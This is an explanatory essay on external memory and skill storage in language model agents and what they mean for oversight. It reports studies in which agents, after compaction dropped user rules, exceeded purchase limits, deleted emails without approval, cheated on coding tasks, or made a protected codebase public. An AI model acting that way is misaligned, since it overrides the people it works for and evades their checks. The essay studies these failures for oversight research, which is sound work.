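# External Memory and Skill Storage in Language Model Agents, and What They Mean for Oversight

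## What external memory adds to a language model agent

A language model agent consists of a language model and a program that runs it in a loop. The program gives the model tools, such as a web browser or an ordering system, and feeds the results back to it. Many agents also have an external memory, which is information the program keeps outside the model's original weights (the numbers that training fixed) and outside the text the model is currently reading, so that later tasks can use it. The program keeps this information in a store, such as a folder of files or a database. Each item in the store is a record, which can be a note about a conversation, a fact about a user, a short program, or a list of numbers that nobody can read.

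### Why the model forgets

A language model computes its next words from its weights and its context window, which is the text it can read in a single call. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so yesterday's conversation can affect today's answer only if something puts a trace of it back into the context window. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) call language models "stateless" for this reason. Even within one task, the program that calls the model has to maintain continuity. Before each call, it assembles a text from the instruction, the earlier steps and the latest tool result. It then extracts the chosen action from the model's output, carries it out, and adds the result to the text for the next call. If the program discards that text when the task ends, the next task starts with no record of the previous one.

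*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) gives three reasons to doubt that a large enough context window would make an external store unnecessary: rereading a whole history at every step is wasteful, an agent that runs for decades would probably outgrow any window, and models tend to do worse on very long inputs. Better engineering could weaken all three. But *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry information from task to task, points out that the window's contents are also lost when the call ends. An agent therefore still needs a way to choose what history to keep and to store it between calls.

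An invented example, a purchasing agent for a small company, shows what a store changes. Its store holds three records:

- **Record A (3 March):** "User bought desk chairs from the cheapest supplier."
- **Record B (10 March):** "User said safety equipment must come from a certified supplier, whatever the price."
- **Record C (1 April):** "User prefers the cheapest supplier." The agent wrote this one itself, as a summary of A and B.

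On 2 April the user asks the agent to order twelve safety helmets. Without a store, the model would see the request and the suppliers' prices, and would have to guess what the user wants or ask. With one, the program looks for records relevant to the purchase and places them in the context window. If only record C gets there, the agent seems to have a good reason to buy the cheapest helmets, certified or not. This happens without any tampering, because the summary includes the chairs but omits the rule about safety equipment.

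A store of this kind changes as the agent works. In retrieval-augmented generation, a common technique, a program looks up passages in a body of documents and gives them to the model, but the documents usually stay as their editors left them. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this static access to knowledge from agent memory. The purchasing agent reads other people's writing when it consults a supplier's catalogue, but its own writing, including its mistakes, when it consults record C.

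### The memory cycle

The cycle starts with an observation when the user types a sentence about safety equipment on 10 March. The program, or the model when the program prompts it, selects the sentence for storage and writes record B. The program then organises the records. It may file them by topic, link them, or compute an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The program may also prompt the model to turn many records into fewer, more general ones. This step, called consolidation, produced record C.

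When the helmet request arrives, the agent performs retrieval, which means choosing which records to give the model for the current step. It then acts on those records, and the outcome can lead it to change the store. If the user returns the helmets and complains, the agent should revise or delete record C. Deleting record A instead would achieve little, because record C, which was derived from it, would remain. Ding and colleagues describe a longer cycle that adds a check between writing and use, an audit of how the agent used its records, and rollback, which returns a store and whatever the agent derived from it to an earlier state.

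Hu and colleagues put the core of this into symbols. Let M be the contents of the store, and φ whatever the latest step produced, such as tool outputs, reasoning or feedback. A formation operation F selects candidates for storage, and an evolution operation E merges them with what is already there, settles conflicts and discards what seems useless:

M′ = F(M, φ), then M″ = E(M′)

Retrieval R draws a signal m from the store, given the agent's current observation o and the task Q. The agent's policy π, the rule by which model and program together turn inputs into an action a, takes that signal as one of its inputs:

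m = R(M, o, Q), and a = π(o, m, Q)

Suppose two companies run the same purchasing agent on the same model and make the same helmet request against the same price list. Then π, Q and o are identical, but the two orders can still differ because m depends on M, which depends on everything the program has stored since the agent first ran.

The operations need not all run at every step. Some systems retrieve only once, when the task begins. A purchasing agent built that way might open a long shopping list, find helmets on line forty, and not look for record B because its only retrieval has already happened.

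### Episodic, semantic and procedural memory

The usual names for what a store holds come from psychology. In 1972 Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, for personal events and their relations in time and space, from semantic memory, for organised knowledge of words, concepts, facts and rules. He later said that the distinction "was not at all original" and that the idea came to him after a 1971 conference in Pittsburgh. Several speakers there used the phrase "semantic memory", borrowed from an unpublished doctoral dissertation by Ross Quillian, and they did not seem to him to be discussing what psychologists had studied since the 1880s. He wanted a separate name for what psychologists had studied. "Event memory" was already in use, so he adapted the word "nonepisodic" from a book by the philosopher Stanley Munsat.

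DeChant uses Paris to illustrate the difference between episodic and semantic memory. Remembering a trip there is episodic, and knowing that it is the capital of France is semantic. Knowing a fact about oneself, such as one's city of birth, is also semantic if it doesn't bring a particular occasion to mind. Many psychologists list a third kind, procedural memory, which is memory of how to do something, such as ride a bicycle.

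In agents, episodic memory means records of particular events the agent took part in, such as A and B. Semantic memory means records of general facts, such as record C, stored without the event in which the agent learned them. These can include facts about a user. A single conversation can yield both kinds of memory. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that can log that a user accepted a Tokyo itinerary, or store the preference "prefer trains; fewer transfers". Procedural memory consists of skills, which are procedures stored as code or written instructions that the agent can reuse. A script that fills in the company's order form would be a skill.

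The psychological terms overstate what the software does. Tulving (2002), in *Episodic Memory*, links episodic memory to conscious re-experience of one's own past and thinks it is probably unique to humans. A file of dated notes involves no such re-experience. DeChant points to a weaker definition, which only requires episodic memory to combine what happened with when and where. Researchers have used that standard to credit scrub jays with episodic memory, since the birds behave as though they recall which food they hid, where, and how long ago. Only the weaker definition applies to a store of records, and it leaves open whether agents experience anything.

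Computer scientists built these distinctions into working programs long before language models existed. They started with the production system, a set of rules that each pair a condition with an action. In Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's example of a thermostat, one rule calls for repairs and turns on an electric heater when the temperature drops below 32 degrees. Soar, a program for modelling general intelligence, combines such rules with several memories. Its working memory holds current perceptions, goals and intermediate results, while its long-term memory has separate parts for rules (procedural), facts (semantic) and sequences of past behaviour (episodic). In each cycle, Soar compares the conditions of its rules with working memory, uses the matching rules to propose and rank actions, picks the best, and applies further rules to carry it out. It can also write new rules for itself.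 ACT-R, a related architecture, gives each stored fact an activation that decays with time and determines whether the fact is retrieved. It chooses among its rules by their estimated usefulness.

Sumers and colleagues adapted this scheme for language agents as CoALA, and most later work on agent memory borrows its vocabulary. In CoALA, working memory is a data structure that the program maintains between calls to the model and uses to build each prompt. Long-term memory is divided into episodic, semantic and procedural memory. Reading from long-term memory is called retrieval and writing to it is called learning, and the agent chooses both as actions, alongside actions on the outside world. Procedural memory consists of the model's weights and the agent's own code. It cannot start out empty, because the agent needs some code to run. Sumers and colleagues consider writing to procedural memory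 "significantly riskier" than writing to episodic or semantic memory, since new code can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. They also noted in 2023 that researchers had studied adding to memory far more than changing or deleting existing memories.

Older architectures such as Soar and ACT-R kept the types of memory separate by construction, but language agents have lost some of that separation. Ding and colleagues observe that in a language agent, a skill, a fact and an event are often the same kind of text with a different tag, and nothing prevents one from being used as another. Record C is written as an observation about the user, but a model that reads it before a purchase will probably treat it as an instruction.

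*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) makes the related criticism that CoALA names episodic and semantic memory without giving them different rules for change. It proposes that a fact should stand until newer evidence replaces it, while an experience should fade unless the agent consolidates it into something lasting. Record B fits this scheme badly because it describes an event, a remark on 10 March, that set a standing rule. Letting the record fade would be a mistake, and the agent lost it by consolidating it.

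Commercial services already apply such rules, and developers no longer have to build a memory from scratch. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* documents a managed service that extracts facts, events, instructions and tasks from conversations. A new fact or instruction replaces an older one on the same topic, though the history keeps both. Events accumulate without replacing one another, and tasks lose priority when the session ends. The service also keeps the raw conversation word for word. If such a service filed B and C under one topic, the agent would recall the later record, C, instead of B, but B would remain in the history.

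### Symbolic, natural-language and learned records

Records of any of these types can be symbolic or in natural language. Symbolic memory consists of records with a fixed formal meaning, such as database rows, graph links and program code. Record B could be a row with "safety equipment" in one column and "certified suppliers only" in another, and an ordinary program could block any order that violates it. Natural-language memory consists of ordinary text, like records A, B and C as they stand. A person can read it immediately, but the model has to interpret it, for example by deciding whether "cheapest" includes delivery.

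Learned memory stores content as vectors (lists of numbers), cached activations (intermediate results that the model computed from earlier text), or changes to the model's weights. People cannot read any of these directly. If someone fine-tuned the purchasing agent on its past orders, it might come to favour cheap suppliers without that preference being written in any file.

Surveys classify agent memory slightly differently. Hu and colleagues distinguish token-level, parametric and latent memory, which correspond roughly to readable units, weights and hidden states. Huang and colleagues call memory in weights and caches internal and memory in separate stores external. For oversight, it makes more sense to treat anything that wasn't part of the original model as external. This puts weight changes that come from the agent's own history in the same category as its notes, because tests of the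 original model would not have covered those changes.

Real systems mix the forms. Cloudflare stores most memories as both text and embeddings. The embedding helps find the text, which people can still read. What the agent learned is harder to inspect when the only copy is a vector.

### Oversight when the past can act

Oversight means that people, or systems acting for them, can find out what an agent does and why, and can correct it. Ding and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent that resets after each task mostly means checking the current task. On their account, the agent is well behaved if its current prompt is clean and it has permission for its tool calls. They write that this arrangement is convenient "precisely because it makes the past irrelevant". This is slightly overstated, since the model's training is also part of the agent's past. But the weights stay the same from task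 to task, so tests run last month examined the same weights the agent uses today.

An agent with external memory can act on records from earlier runs, so inspecting its current model, prompt and permissions may not explain what it does. This applies even to an agent that runs once a day, provided it can use what it stored. Old records can shape a new action, as when a stored preference fills in a default, or when the agent relies on an old summary instead of newer evidence because the summary is easier to retrieve. They can also authorise an action, as when a saved credential still opens an account after the user meant the access to end. Record C, a stored preference, shapes the choice of helmets. If the program lets the agent buy without asking whenever a stored preference covers the case, C also authorises the purchase. An inspector who checked only the model, the prompt and the ordering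 tool's permissions on 2 April would find nothing wrong.

Ding and colleagues insist on controls only where an agent both retains a record and acts on it with consequences. For records that really are short-lived, they accept the objection that concern about memory is overblown, because much of what agents store is disposable, a user can overwrite a wrong preference, and an agent that serves one trusted person may not need elaborate controls. But nobody can reliably tell, when a record is written, whether it will need controls. Record A concerned desk chairs and could reasonably have been called trivial on 3 March, but it became dangerous on 1 April, when the agent generalised it.

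Stored records can also help people oversee an agent. DeChant expects an agent that remembers its own actions to be easier to monitor, explain and control, but also more capable and in some ways harder to understand. How much the records help depends partly on memory faithfulness, the degree to which a record's readable content matches its actual effect on the agent's behaviour. It also depends on whether anyone can trace an action to the records behind it, and correct those records along with everything the agent made from them. These properties may well differ between a database row, a sentence and a change to the weights, so the way an agent stores its memories partly determines how far people can oversee it.

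## How an agent writes and condenses records of its past

Most of what an agent sees never becomes a record. On 10 March the purchasing agent's program might have handled an hour of conversation, several price lists and replies from the ordering system. Record B is one sentence from all that, and record C, written three weeks later, leaves that sentence out. Anyone who oversees the agent needs to know at which step information is lost, and whether the agent keeps anything that would reveal the loss.

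### From the log to the record

Writing a record usually starts from a raw log of messages, tool calls and results in the order they occurred. Keeping the log takes no judgement, but the next step, extraction, does, because the program has to turn a stretch of the log into short statements that make sense on their own. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that prepares for this by splitting each message into separate facts, replacing words like "she" or "next Tuesday" with names and dates, and removing greetings. If the user's words were "usual rule for safety kit, certified only, don't care what it costs", extraction has to turn them into record B.

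The program can then store the candidate as a new record, use it to change an old one, or drop it. Some designs make this choice with fixed rules, which anyone can read and which give the same result each time. Others prompt a model to choose, either in a separate call or during the agent's work. A model can recognise an offhand remark as a standing instruction, which fixed rules may miss, but its choices are harder to check.

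### Memory streams and self-managed memory

In 2023 a simulation called Generative Agents put 25 characters, each run by a language model, into a small virtual town. Each character had a memory stream, a list of what it did and perceived, with the times each entry was written and last used. When the program added an entry, it had the model rate the event's importance from 1 to 10. Tidying a room got 2 and asking someone out got 8. The program later used this rating, together with recency and relevance, to choose which memories to retrieve.

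The characters couldn't generalise from a list of events alone. A student called Klaus, when asked whom he would most like to spend an hour with, chose the dormitory neighbour he met most often, although the two only ever passed each other. The designers added reflections, general statements that the model writes about the events. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times in a simulated day, the program gave the model the 100 latest records and prompted it for three broad questions they could answer. The program searched the stream with each question, then prompted the model for insights and the numbers of the records behind each one. One insight was that Klaus was dedicated to his research. With reflections available, he chose Maria, who also did research.

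The program stored each reflection in the same stream as the events, with pointers to its evidence, and later reflections could build on earlier ones. Record C is a reflection in this sense, and in Generative Agents it would have carried pointers to the records the model cited for it. If those records included B, a person who doubted C could have followed the pointer to the safety rule, though C itself would have been no more accurate.

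*MemGPT* (2023) has the agent manage its own memory. The design copies virtual memory, in which an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk so that programs can run as if the machine had more memory. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes three tiers in MemGPT: the context window, a searchable database of all past messages, and an archive for documents and long-term knowledge. The agent moves text between tiers by calling functions, such as one that searches the archive. After each user message or timer event, it can carry out several memory operations before it replies.

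This arrangement relies heavily on the agent's attention. On 10 March the purchasing agent would have had to notice, while busy with something else, that it should call a function to save a remark about safety equipment. On 2 April it would have had to think to search for that remark. In the second kind of failure, which the survey calls "memory blindness", the agent doesn't know that the fact it needs is in the archive.

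### Extracted facts, linked notes and dated graphs

Later systems do more work when they write a record. *Mem0* (2025) presents a long-term memory for agents in production use. Zhang and colleagues describe it as extracting the salient information from conversations, and they class it with systems that let a language model alone choose what to keep. These systems also have to reconcile new facts with old ones. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a study of models' internal workings as they handle memory, uses a short prompt for this step. In it, the model acts as a memory manager, receives an existing memory and a new fact, and must name the event that should follow. Given record A and then record B, a model could sensibly keep both, since one is about chairs and the other about safety equipment. It could also treat B as a correction of A, or as too narrow to matter.

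*A-MEM* (2025) borrows from the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping many small, densely cross-referenced notes. Each A-MEM note has keywords, tags, a description of its context and links to related notes (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, the released code calls the model twice for every new memory. The first call builds the note, and the second links it to its neighbours and can rewrite their context and tags. A run of cheap furniture orders might therefore lead the model to retag record B from "safety rule" to "supplier preferences", even though nobody had mentioned safety equipment again.

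Zep, a 2025 system that *Memanto* (2026) cites, stores memory as a temporal knowledge graph, a network of people and things whose links carry dates. Record B could be stored as a link from the user to certified suppliers, valid from 10 March. If the rule changed, the program could mark the link as ended that day and keep it, so the store would still show which rule applied in March. The restriction to safety equipment would be kept only if the extraction step added it to the graph.

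### Admission by formula

Zhang and colleagues object that systems like these either hoard whatever comes in or depend on model judgements that are costly and hard to audit. Their alternative, A-MAC, gives each candidate memory m a score between 0 and 1:

S(m) = w₁ · utility + w₂ · confidence + w₃ · novelty + w₄ · recency + w₅ · type prior

The weights w add up to 1, and the program admits the candidate if the score reaches a threshold. Only utility needs a language model, which rates in one call whether the information is actionable, likely to answer a later question, or a lasting constraint or preference. Confidence measures how much of the candidate's wording appears, in the same order, in some passage of the conversation, so invented details score low. Novelty is one minus the embedding similarity between the candidate and the closest stored record. Recency halves about every 69 hours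 after someone mentions the fact. The type prior comes from pattern-matching rules that favour preferences and statements of identity over passing states.

If an admitted candidate is close in meaning to an existing record but differs in content and scores higher, the program replaces the old record with a merged version. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights and the threshold to conversations labeled for what deserved storing. They had about 1,500 candidate memories from 30 conversations and held some back for testing. On the test memories, A-MAC kept 97% of those worth keeping, but only 42% of what it admitted was worth keeping. A-MEM kept all the worthwhile memories, and 37% of what it admitted was worth keeping.

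The type prior, a crude rule about kinds of statement, mattered most on this benchmark. Removing it lowered F1, a measure that combines those two percentages, from 0.583 to 0.476. Removing confidence, the safeguard against invention, lowered F1 by only 0.015.

Confidence also doesn't account for conflicting records. Suppose record C is being considered for admission, and records A and B are the passages it is checked against. Four of C's five words ("User", "the", "cheapest", "supplier") occur in that order in A, which gives a score of about 0.62 on the usual balanced form of the measure. B conflicts with C, but this doesn't lower the score, because the formula uses only the best-matching passage.

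### How the safety rule disappears

Records A and B total 21 words, and record C has five. The eight-word summary "Cheapest supplier, except certified suppliers for safety equipment" would have kept the exception, so a shortage of space hardly justifies losing it. If the agent condenses its store again on 1 May and works from C, the text it summarises will no longer contain the safety rule.

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from context compaction, which is similar to consolidation but takes place within one long task. When the context window is nearly full, the program has a model summarise the older text and continues from the summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested how compaction affects rules. Each test session opened with a rule, continued with a long period of harmless work, and ended with a request that the agent could most naturally fulfil by breaking the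 rule. Five of the nine rules were house rules that a model has no reason to follow unless someone states them, such as a $100 limit on purchases. The other four were norms that models often follow unprompted, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

Chen ran seven models from seven families through the nine tasks, three times each, under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The conditions included sessions with no rule, with attacks and with a defence, and each rate pooled across models comes from the 189 episodes in one condition. Ordinary code, not a model, checked whether the agent's final tool call broke the rule. No model broke the rule when it was in full view. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash and zero for GLM-5.1. Models that had never seen the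 rule did what it forbade in 47% of episodes, so compaction undid nearly two thirds of the rule's effect. Violations of house rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for the other norms. Violations of the purchase limit rose by 43 points.

The missing rule, rather than summarising itself, seems to cause the violations. On five of the models, Chen had another model check whether the condensed text still contained the rule. The agent never broke the rule when it was there, but the violation rate was 38% when it was missing. (These figures include sessions with attacks.) GLM-5.1 violated the rule 60% of the time with a summary that omitted it, and restoring the rule to the same summary brought the rate back to zero. In another test on the house rules, GLM-5.1 broke them in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. *The Missing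 Boundary* (2026) found the same pattern in four domains. Agents stayed within their limits when they had the full context or a summary that kept the constraints, but crossed them in 87% of cases when the summary omitted the constraints.

Chen's results also apply to external memory. Violations rose by 45 points when the rule arrived as a memory entry, but didn't rise when it was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that compaction left unchanged. So if record B enters the context at the start of a long task, compaction could remove it before the agent orders the helmets, even though the record is still intact in the store.

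The summaries in Chen's main test were deliberately short. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 increased the share of summaries that kept the rule from 23% to 88% and cut violations from 28% to 7%. Longer summaries help, but the problem returns with longer histories. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, condensed histories of about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models measure text) and found that only 17% of the users' side instructions survived on average. In one test, they told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without approval. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced this to 13, so the missing instruction was not the only cause.

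Most of the summarisers in that study were fairly small open models. Frontier models do better, though not reliably. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of users' constraints survived the next summary. The summaries lost 6% of descriptions of what to build, but about 36% of instructions about how to work or what to leave alone. Record B limits how the agent may buy, so it resembles the instructions that were lost more often.

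They also gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted about half a rule per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted nearly all three. The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the omissions may not explain it.

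Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary favours what it needs to continue the task, and an agent can continue without a prohibition. This hypothesis fits record C, since the safety rule has no bearing on most purchases. It also suggests storing rules outside the summary. Chen's program copies them word for word into a protected block of about 47 tokens and reinserts the block after every compaction, which brought violations to zero in the main test. Wang and colleagues have a small model read only the user's messages and add any constraints to a separate list, which retained over 90% of them. Either method could have protected record B if it had been recognised as a rule on 10 March. Chen concedes that the program cannot preserve rules nobody has stated in quotable form.

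### Scoring a store before anything is retrieved

If the agent orders the wrong helmets on 2 April, the order alone doesn't reveal which step failed. The agent may never have stored the safety rule, retrieval may have missed it, or the model may have read it and ignored it. Bhargava and Barrento (2026), in *MEMAUDIT*, isolate the writing step by scoring the store itself. They fix a sequence of experiences, several possible records of each one (the raw passage, an extracted fact, a summary and so on), the storage cost of every record, a total budget, and the pieces of evidence that future questions will need. The value of a store X is

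F(X) = Σᵣ wᵣ · min(1, Σᵤ aᵤᵣ)

Here wᵣ is the importance of evidence r, and aᵤᵣ is how fully record u in the store supplies it, from 0 to 1. The minimum keeps repeated copies of the same evidence from adding extra value. An exact search then finds the highest value any store could reach within the budget, and a system's result is the fraction of that value its own store reaches.

Suppose future questions need the user's habit for furniture, with weight 1, and the rule for safety equipment, with weight 3. With room for 21 words, the best store holds A and B and scores 4. A store that holds only C covers the furniture habit and scores 1, a quarter of the best score. It scores low because C omits the safety rule. The false preference in C doesn't affect the score, since the measure doesn't penalize misleading records.

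Bhargava and Barrento applied the method to records that Mem0, A-MEM and Letta had written for 87 examples based on long conversations. MemGPT later became Letta, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). The researchers cut each store to 100 words and counted the system's own records among the candidates for the best possible store. Letta's store reached 0.73 of the best possible value and Mem0's reached 0.43. But an ideal selection from Mem0's records, made with knowledge of the questions, would have reached 0.89, against 0.77 for Letta. Mem0 had extracted the useful evidence but chose badly among its records when space ran short.

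A-Mem scored zero because its shortest full notes averaged 1,768 words and none fit within the 100-word limit. A version with only the notes' metadata scored 0.18. None of the three systems was designed for such a tight limit, so the scores are a poor guide to how they perform in ordinary use.

In a separate set of synthetic tests, Bhargava and Barrento removed the option to store a notice that an older fact no longer holds. The best possible store then had only 52% to 82% of its former value, depending on the budget. A system that can only add facts will therefore handle outdated ones poorly, however well it selects what to store.

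### What is left for an inspector

Bhargava and Barrento can measure what a memory store lacks because they have the original experiences to compare it with. An inspector can do the same only if the system keeps a raw log.

| Design | What decides which records to keep | What an inspector can read |
|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | The program logs every observation; a model writes reflections | Both log and summaries, with pointers between them |
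| MemGPT | The agent, through function calls | Both the full message history and the agent's own notes |
| Mem0 | A model | A summary, in the form of extracted facts |
| A-MEM | A model | Notes, with descriptions that later notes may have changed |
| A-MAC | A formula with one model-rated signal | A summary, in the form of admitted and merged records, with scores that explain each admission |
| Context compaction | A model | A summary, plus the log if the program saves it |

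An agent can keep both and use a fixed rule to derive one from the other, as Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift*. In their example, a robot fails three times to grip a glass cup with a force of 15 newtons and succeeds twelve times with 25. The program adds each attempt to a log that it never edits, then computes a database row that recommends 25 newtons, with a confidence value, the number of observations and a pointer to the supporting events. Anyone with the log can run the rule again and get the same row. Qin and colleagues put off a version that uses a language model because its variable output would complicate audits. But their method suits outcomes that a program can count, and so fits poorly with record B, a sentence that the user said once.

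An agent may not make good use of a saved log. In one test, Salle and colleagues wrote the full history to a file before each compaction and gave the file's location in the summary. This did no better than the summary alone, and on one benchmark GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They measured task performance, not whether agents went back to the file for a lost rule, so the test doesn't show whether a saved log would have helped the purchasing agent. The log would at least have let a person find the user's words of 10 March.

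## How stored records are retrieved and reach the model

Saving what the user said on 10 March helps only if the agent reads it when buying safety equipment. If the program's search on 2 April does not return record B, the safety rule will not affect the order, just as if someone had deleted it.

### Search by embedding

Many agents search by comparing embeddings, which often run to a thousand numbers or more. The program computes one for each record it stores and another for the helmet request when that arrives. It then computes the cosine similarity of the request and each record, which measures how nearly their embeddings point in the same direction:

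cos(q, r) = (q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ) / (|q| × |r|)

Here q is the request, r is the record, and |q| and |r| are their lengths if we draw them as arrows. A result of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. With embeddings of two numbers, a request at (3, 4) and a record at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. A record at (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0 to the same request.

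The program ranks the records by similarity and gives the model the k highest-ranked, a step known as top-k selection. The designer chooses k. If k is 5, the sixth record does not reach the model, even if the task depends on it.

Embedding search can match a request for "hard hats" to a rule about "safety equipment", although they share no words. It is much worse at telling a rule from its replacement, because both concern the same topic. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, found that embedding search returned old and new values side by side, with no sign of which was newer.

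An inspector can read the request, the retrieved records and, if the program logs them, the scores and the records that narrowly missed being retrieved. But if record B scores 0.70 and record C scores 0.60, nobody can identify the words that made the difference, because the individual numbers in an embedding have no stated meaning. So an inspector may be able to read every record in the store and still not know why the agent read one and missed another. The best the inspector can do is reword a record, run the search again and see whether the ranking changes.

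Condensing records can also make them harder to find. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven memory systems with plain retrieval, which cuts the raw history into chunks and searches those. In some cases a system had kept the necessary evidence but had split it across several records, mixed it with unrelated material, or rephrased it so that it no longer resembled the question. Searching the raw history alongside the processed records raised accuracy on one benchmark from 73.6% to 82.8% for a system called SimpleMem, and by 3 and 5 points for two others. This is a practical reason to keep and search the raw log, apart from its use to inspectors.

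### Keywords, links and repeated searches

Keyword search counts the words that a request and a record share, and gives more weight to words that few records contain. BM25, a standard formula for this, also limits how much repeating a word raises the score and adjusts for the length of the text. For the request "order twelve safety helmets", keyword search correctly picks record B, because B contains "safety" and records A and C share no words with the request. It would fail if the user had asked for hard hats instead.

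Keyword search is much easier to check because the inspector can see exactly which words produced the match. He and colleagues found that even a bare version, which only weights shared words by rarity, scored above 50% on some long-term memory benchmarks.

Graph traversal follows links between records. If the store links helmets to safety equipment, and safety equipment to certified suppliers, the program can start at "helmets" and reach the rule about certified suppliers in two steps. The path shows why the program retrieved the rule, and a person can read and dispute that reason. But the program can only follow links that extraction created, and if it uses embeddings to choose where to start, the reason for that starting point is opaque.

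Graphs haven't clearly improved accuracy either. *EnSIMem* (2026) reproduces published scores on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations spread over many sessions. Plain retrieval scored 63.3%, Zep 61.6% and HippoRAG, another graph system, 47.1%. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark that He and colleagues tested, the later HippoRAG2 scored lower than plain retrieval with two rounds of search. PlugMem, also built on a graph, scored higher than that baseline in two of the nine.

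An agent can also direct the search itself by writing a query, reading the results, and deciding whether to search again with different words. This leaves the inspector a list of queries in plain language. If the purchasing agent searched only for "cheapest helmet supplier" before placing the order, the inspector could see from the log that it never looked for a safety rule.

A second round of retrieval raised accuracy from 82% to 90% when He and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 100 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories. But these were questions, which prompt an agent to search in a way that an order for helmets may not.

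### Recency, importance and relevance

None of these methods considers how old a record is or how much it matters. The virtual town in *Generative Agents* (2023) used a score that does, and according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) most retrieval-based memories still use it:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the record, so it halves in a little under six game days. Importance is the model's rating from 1 to 10. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the record and the current situation. The program rescales each of the three so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds them with equal weights.

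The table applies the score to the helmet order, assuming the agent has read none of the three records since writing them. The recency values follow from the dates, but the importance ratings and cosines are invented.

| | Record A (chairs) | Record B (safety rule) | Record C (summary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours since writing | 720 | 552 | 24 |
| Recency, before and after rescaling | 0.027 → 0 | 0.063 → 0.04 | 0.887 → 1 |
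| Importance, before and after rescaling | 3 → 0 | 9 → 1 | 6 → 0.5 |
| Cosine, before and after rescaling | 0.30 → 0 | 0.70 → 1 | 0.60 → 0.75 |
| Total | 0 | 2.04 | 2.25 |

Record B, the safety rule, is the most important and most relevant of the three, but it ranks below C. If the context window has room for only one record, the agent reads C and never sees the safety rule. Generative Agents used as many top-ranked records as would fit, so all three short sentences would have reached the model. The one-record limit in this example represents the shortage of space when a real store holds thousands of records.

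Record A, the note about desk chairs, comes last on every count, but its presence changes which record ranks first. If it were deleted, the scores would be rescaled between B and C alone. B, the safety rule, would get 0 for recency and 1 for each of the others, and would rank first with a total of 2. C would get 1 for recency and 0 for the others. An inspector who wants to reproduce the agent's choice therefore needs the whole store as it stood on 2 April, including records that seem unrelated to helmets.

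Records already in use also score higher, because each retrieval resets a record's recency. If the agent had read record B at any time in the previous eleven days, B would have scored higher than C. Instead, C's recency is reset, and B's continues to fall until the next order. This works well for a character in a simulated town who should remember this morning's conversation, but badly for a safety rule, because a company may buy safety equipment twice a year and the rule should count just as much the second time.

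### True records in the wrong place

A larger k would give the model both B and C, and the model would have to work out which one applies to helmets. Models often apply even accurate records too widely. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied this with 105 invented scenarios that pair facts about a user's private life with a professional task. In one, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before it merges a large product catalogue.

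Each scenario had a tool with critical settings, where a bad value could do real damage. Dabas and colleagues ran each scenario without memories, with neutral memories, and with five or six memories that reflected a single trait, such as impatience or always choosing the cheapest option. A rule-based program then counted the critical settings that had a worse value than in the run without memories. All eight models set more of them worse with single-trait memories (38% to 83%, depending on the model) than with neutral ones (5% to 12%).

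It persisted when the memories passed through Mem0 and two other memory systems. These systems often stored a preference without its personal context, then later retrieved it because of superficial similarities in wording. The model then received what looked like a general instruction. Record C has the same defect because it doesn't show that the cheap purchase was of desk chairs.

To see whether real tools are exposed, Dabas and colleagues had a language model scan the descriptions of 6,062 publicly listed tools on 288 servers. It flagged 608 as having settings that memories of this kind could shift. They then tested random samples of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, using copies of the tool descriptions and no live systems, and produced the effect in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. With a tool for creating projects on GitLab, a site for storing code, the agent switched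 a codebase subject to health privacy law from private to public.

These percentages measure how far memories can push a model under bad conditions, not how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers refined each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. When they replaced the memories with ones written for other scenarios, so that the wording no longer matched the tool, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. The scenarios also separate private life from work very clearly. The line is harder to draw for the purchasing agent, because chairs and helmets are both company purchases and a preference for low prices may well apply to both.

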